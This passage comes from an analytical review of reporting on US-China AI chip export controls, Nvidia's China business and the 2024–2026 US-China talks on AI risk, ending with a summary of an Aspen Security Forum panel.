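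China had been discouraging purchases since the summer of 2025, when regulators questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to control the chip or take data from it. Nvidia said there were none and blamed the suspicion partly on American bills that would have required tracking features in its chips. In September 2025 Chinese antitrust officials preliminarily found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the weaker products that American law required. Tang and Tran also describe reports that Beijing allowed some imports only if the buyer also bought enough Chinese chips. They conclude that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train AI models in the short term but would not keep them dependent on American technology.

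Reporting from Washington can follow US export licences closely and still miss whether China will allow the sales. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter that ended in April 2026. It told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the country's data-centre market because it could not offer a competitive product that both governments would approve.

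The company has kept growing despite the loss. Revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These were the first results since Huang stepped down as chief executive, with Kress in charge for now. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Given these figures, Huang's old argument that controls would leave American chipmakers without enough money to invest looks weak. Nvidia's other argument, that its absence helps rivals build up their own products and customers, does not depend on its current revenue.

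### Chinese customers and rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Cloud providers let customers use their data centres over the internet, and many Chinese AI developers train their models this way. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services.

On 3 November 2026 the FT reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, which caps their Chinese business at 49%. The FT cited five people familiar with the matter, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The rule applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia had not imposed one like it before.

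Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked. Its sales force and regional teams had passed on the rule by word of mouth, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that no official document appears to exist. That makes the story harder to check than the ones about BIS's rules. Proof would probably have to come from a cloud provider willing to speak openly or show its contract. Providers do have a reason to complain, and Udinmwen's (2026) *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* includes a warning that the rule would "definitely hurt business".

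Even if the report is entirely accurate, the cap may reduce China's access to AI chips only modestly. It limits Chinese companies' share of each provider's business, not the number of chips they can rent. A provider with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, and more if it finds enough new customers elsewhere.

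## Briefings and interviews on AI risk talks and the AI race

While tightening its chip controls, the US also asked China to discuss the dangers of AI. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials first met for them in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The FT reported the planned meeting a day earlier, based on what US officials chose to tell reporters. AllSides' *US and China to hold first talks to reduce risk* (2024) and China Economic Review's *China, US hold talks on AI risks* reproduce parts of the FT story without naming its author, so Sevastopulo's role in it is unconfirmed.

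### Before and after Geneva

The FT quoted two unnamed US officials. One said that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy" to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict, and the other spoke of balancing the risks of advanced AI against its opportunities. These polished lines probably came from a background briefing. Officials previewed the talks anonymously on a call with reporters, according to the Associated Press' *China and US envoys will hold first top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024).

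Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (2024) reports that officials expected no joint statement or particular results. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reports that they also stressed that American policies were not up for negotiation. The Decoder's *US and China to hold AI safety talks to prevent miscalculation*, which summarises the FT story, adds that the Americans planned to complain about Chinese uses of AI that threatened US security and were not seeking technical cooperation.

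Some facts were on the record before the meeting. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) named Tarun Chhabra of the White House staff and Seth Center of the State Department as leaders of the American delegation. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported that Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with them.

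The officials' predictions were accurate as far as readers could check them. The two governments published separate accounts, and the White House confirmed that its delegation had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Both sides called the discussion constructive. But Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Beijing also said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure". The American account left this out, although US officials had warned beforehand that their policies were not negotiable, which suggests they expected the chip controls to come up.

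A briefing of this kind is good evidence of what one government wants from a meeting and what it will refuse to discuss. Officials know their own instructions and have little reason to misdescribe the agenda when the other side will give its version two days later. But a briefing before the meeting cannot report what the other side will say, and even after the meeting, the White House did not specify which misuse it meant or how the Chinese had answered.

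Later accounts of the meeting still differ. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that it focused on military uses of AI, which the White House account does not mention. Jake Sullivan concedes that Geneva produced no significant results, but in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) he also says that the two sides identified critical risks that needed further work.

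Several Americans have since blamed the choice of delegates. Rush Doshi, a Biden official who worked on the talks, said Beijing had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

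That explanation is too simple. Diplomats led the Chinese delegation, but the White House's own list of its members also includes the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry and the internet regulator. Chinese officials could also reply that Washington had refused to negotiate on the subject they cared about most.

### A sentence about nuclear weapons

The Biden administration got one agreed statement from this diplomacy, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The United States had been pressing China and Russia on this point since before the Geneva talks.

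Sullivan writes that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He says Chinese officials distrusted American proposals to reduce risk and were reluctant to take a different position from Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. He takes the result as proof that the two countries can manage AI risks together while they compete. He was partly responsible for it, so he has reason to rate it highly.

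MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the statement more modestly. They point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and they negotiated over when and where to say so. On this view, the statement changed neither country's plans. It could still be useful, since a government faces some consequences for breaking a public commitment, but it is weak evidence that China would accept a limit it did not already want.

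### The talks resume under Trump

Trump planned to visit Beijing in the spring of 2026 but postponed the trip during the war with Iran. On 17 March Sevastopulo discussed the delay with Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism. *Sinocism live on US-China relations with the FT's Demetri Sevastopulo* lists their other subjects as Trump's first term, Taiwan and a visit to Washington by Japan's prime minister, but does not list AI.

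Trump had just said the meeting might take place in five or six weeks. According to *US-China; PRC-Vietnam; H200s; China cuts the "Apple tax"* (Bishop, 2026), Sevastopulo thought Beijing might not commit to a new date until the war was over, because Trump might have to postpone again. The summit opened on 14 May, more than eight weeks after the conversation. Sevastopulo was right to doubt Trump's timetable, though the date alone does not show that his explanation was correct.

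By then AI had become more urgent for both governments. On 7 April the American company Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in efforts to restart the talks. According to Semafor, The Wall Street Journal, not the FT, was first to report the plan for a new dialogue. After the summit Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold the dialogue.

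The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry described it as a dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had instead recommended regular contact between technical specialists, with export controls and other trade disputes excluded.

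Xi visited Washington later that month, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the announcement left unclear what would count as an incident or what a warning would contain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

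On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

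Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that the agreement covered "any military decisions", then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is weaker because it would let a commander approve an operation and leave the choice of each target to software.

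In Shenzhen, Xi did call for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is consistent with Bessent's account but much less specific. As with the Geneva briefing, an American official was describing a private conversation, and this time he also presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

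### Whether to talk at all

Supporters of the talks argue that some dangers threaten both countries no matter who builds the models. Sullivan lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, new biological weapons and military systems that start a conflict by accident. Singer adds that a model can cause catastrophic harm "whether [it] is built in San Francisco or Shenzhen". He thinks the prospects for talks are better than in 2024 because Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for them. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials make the more self-interested argument that talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

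Sceptics worry about what China could learn from the talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The disagreement crossed party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, while Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Singer would reduce the risk by limiting what the Americans share. They could discuss how to organise "red teams", which deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that goes into some models.

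Even supporters disagree about what the talks should produce. Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place modest limits on American models. Sullivan's comparison with nuclear arms control shows how hard this would be. Algorithms are harder for inspectors to count than missiles, and it is hard to find out everything a given algorithm can do. Without such checks, each government would have to trust the other to comply.

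MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this problem by asking for less. They want each side to share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, and to adopt only the safeguards it would want anyway. Neither government would then need to trust the other's promises, but the talks could not restrain a government that wanted to take more risks. They also thought analyst Paul Triolo's idea of a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later, the governments agreed on a warning channel, but they have not announced any red lines to go with it.

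Beijing's interest in the chip controls is another difficulty. Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all oppose trading chips for promises about safety. McGuire also argues that tighter controls need not prevent cooperation, and the Shenzhen meeting gave him some support, since the leaders met three days after the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips on 16 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter that left the disputes over chips unresolved. It is harder to tell from a summit whether Chinese experts will speak frankly about their models under these conditions.

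### Sevastopulo questions the head of BIS

The transcript of the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024) is one of the few public records of Sevastopulo questioning officials about AI. He moderated the panel in Colorado two months after the Geneva talks. His guests included Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had led a national commission on AI.

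Sevastopulo reminded Schmidt that the commission's 2021 report had called China a peer of the United States in many uses of AI and a leader in some. Schmidt was now more confident about the US position, saying American AI chips were two to three times as powerful as the best available in China and that the gap would grow to five times, then ten. He also expected China to build AI for its own market instead of setting a global standard. Later accounts cast doubt on that confidence. In May 2026 Singer expected Chinese models to match Mythos's abilities soon, and MacCarthy and Schonander describe how Chinese companies give their models away so that people abroad will build on them.

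Sevastopulo then asked Estevez whether the advanced phone Huawei released in 2023 meant that China had found a way around the controls, or whether officials had expected this when they wrote them. Estevez did not say which. He replied that the phone's chip was worse than the one in Huawei's 2019 model, which he counted as a success, and that Huawei's AI chips worried him more. His bureau had written the controls, so he had an obvious reason to play down the phone in public. Schmidt wanted to speak next, and Sevastopulo did not pursue the question.

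In his most pointed question, Sevastopulo asked whether Estevez gave any credence to the industry's argument that lost Chinese sales hurt American research, or had "dismissed it out of hand". Estevez admitted that the controls were reducing revenue but said that long-term security mattered more, and that many of the affected companies were still doing well in China. Schmidt interrupted to say, "The thesis of your question is false," and pointed to Nvidia's enormous market value. Anja Manuel, a fellow panellist and the forum's executive director, objected that the argument was about companies that make chipmaking equipment. Schmidt conceded the point, and Sevastopulo moved on to trade.

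Estevez also praised Sevastopulo on stage as "always fair in my space". A reporter should want sources to consider him fair, but praise from the head of the agency he covers would not reassure a critic who thinks he is too close to officials. Manuel also praised his articles, then said that coverage of the split between the US and Chinese economies often left out China's part in it. She cited a Chinese directive telling state-owned companies to remove American technology from their systems.

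The panel had no speaker from China. Stephen Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state, came closest to giving Beijing's view. He said Chinese contacts had told him they accepted national security controls in principle, because China has its own, but feared that American controls would keep expanding and wanted to know their limits.
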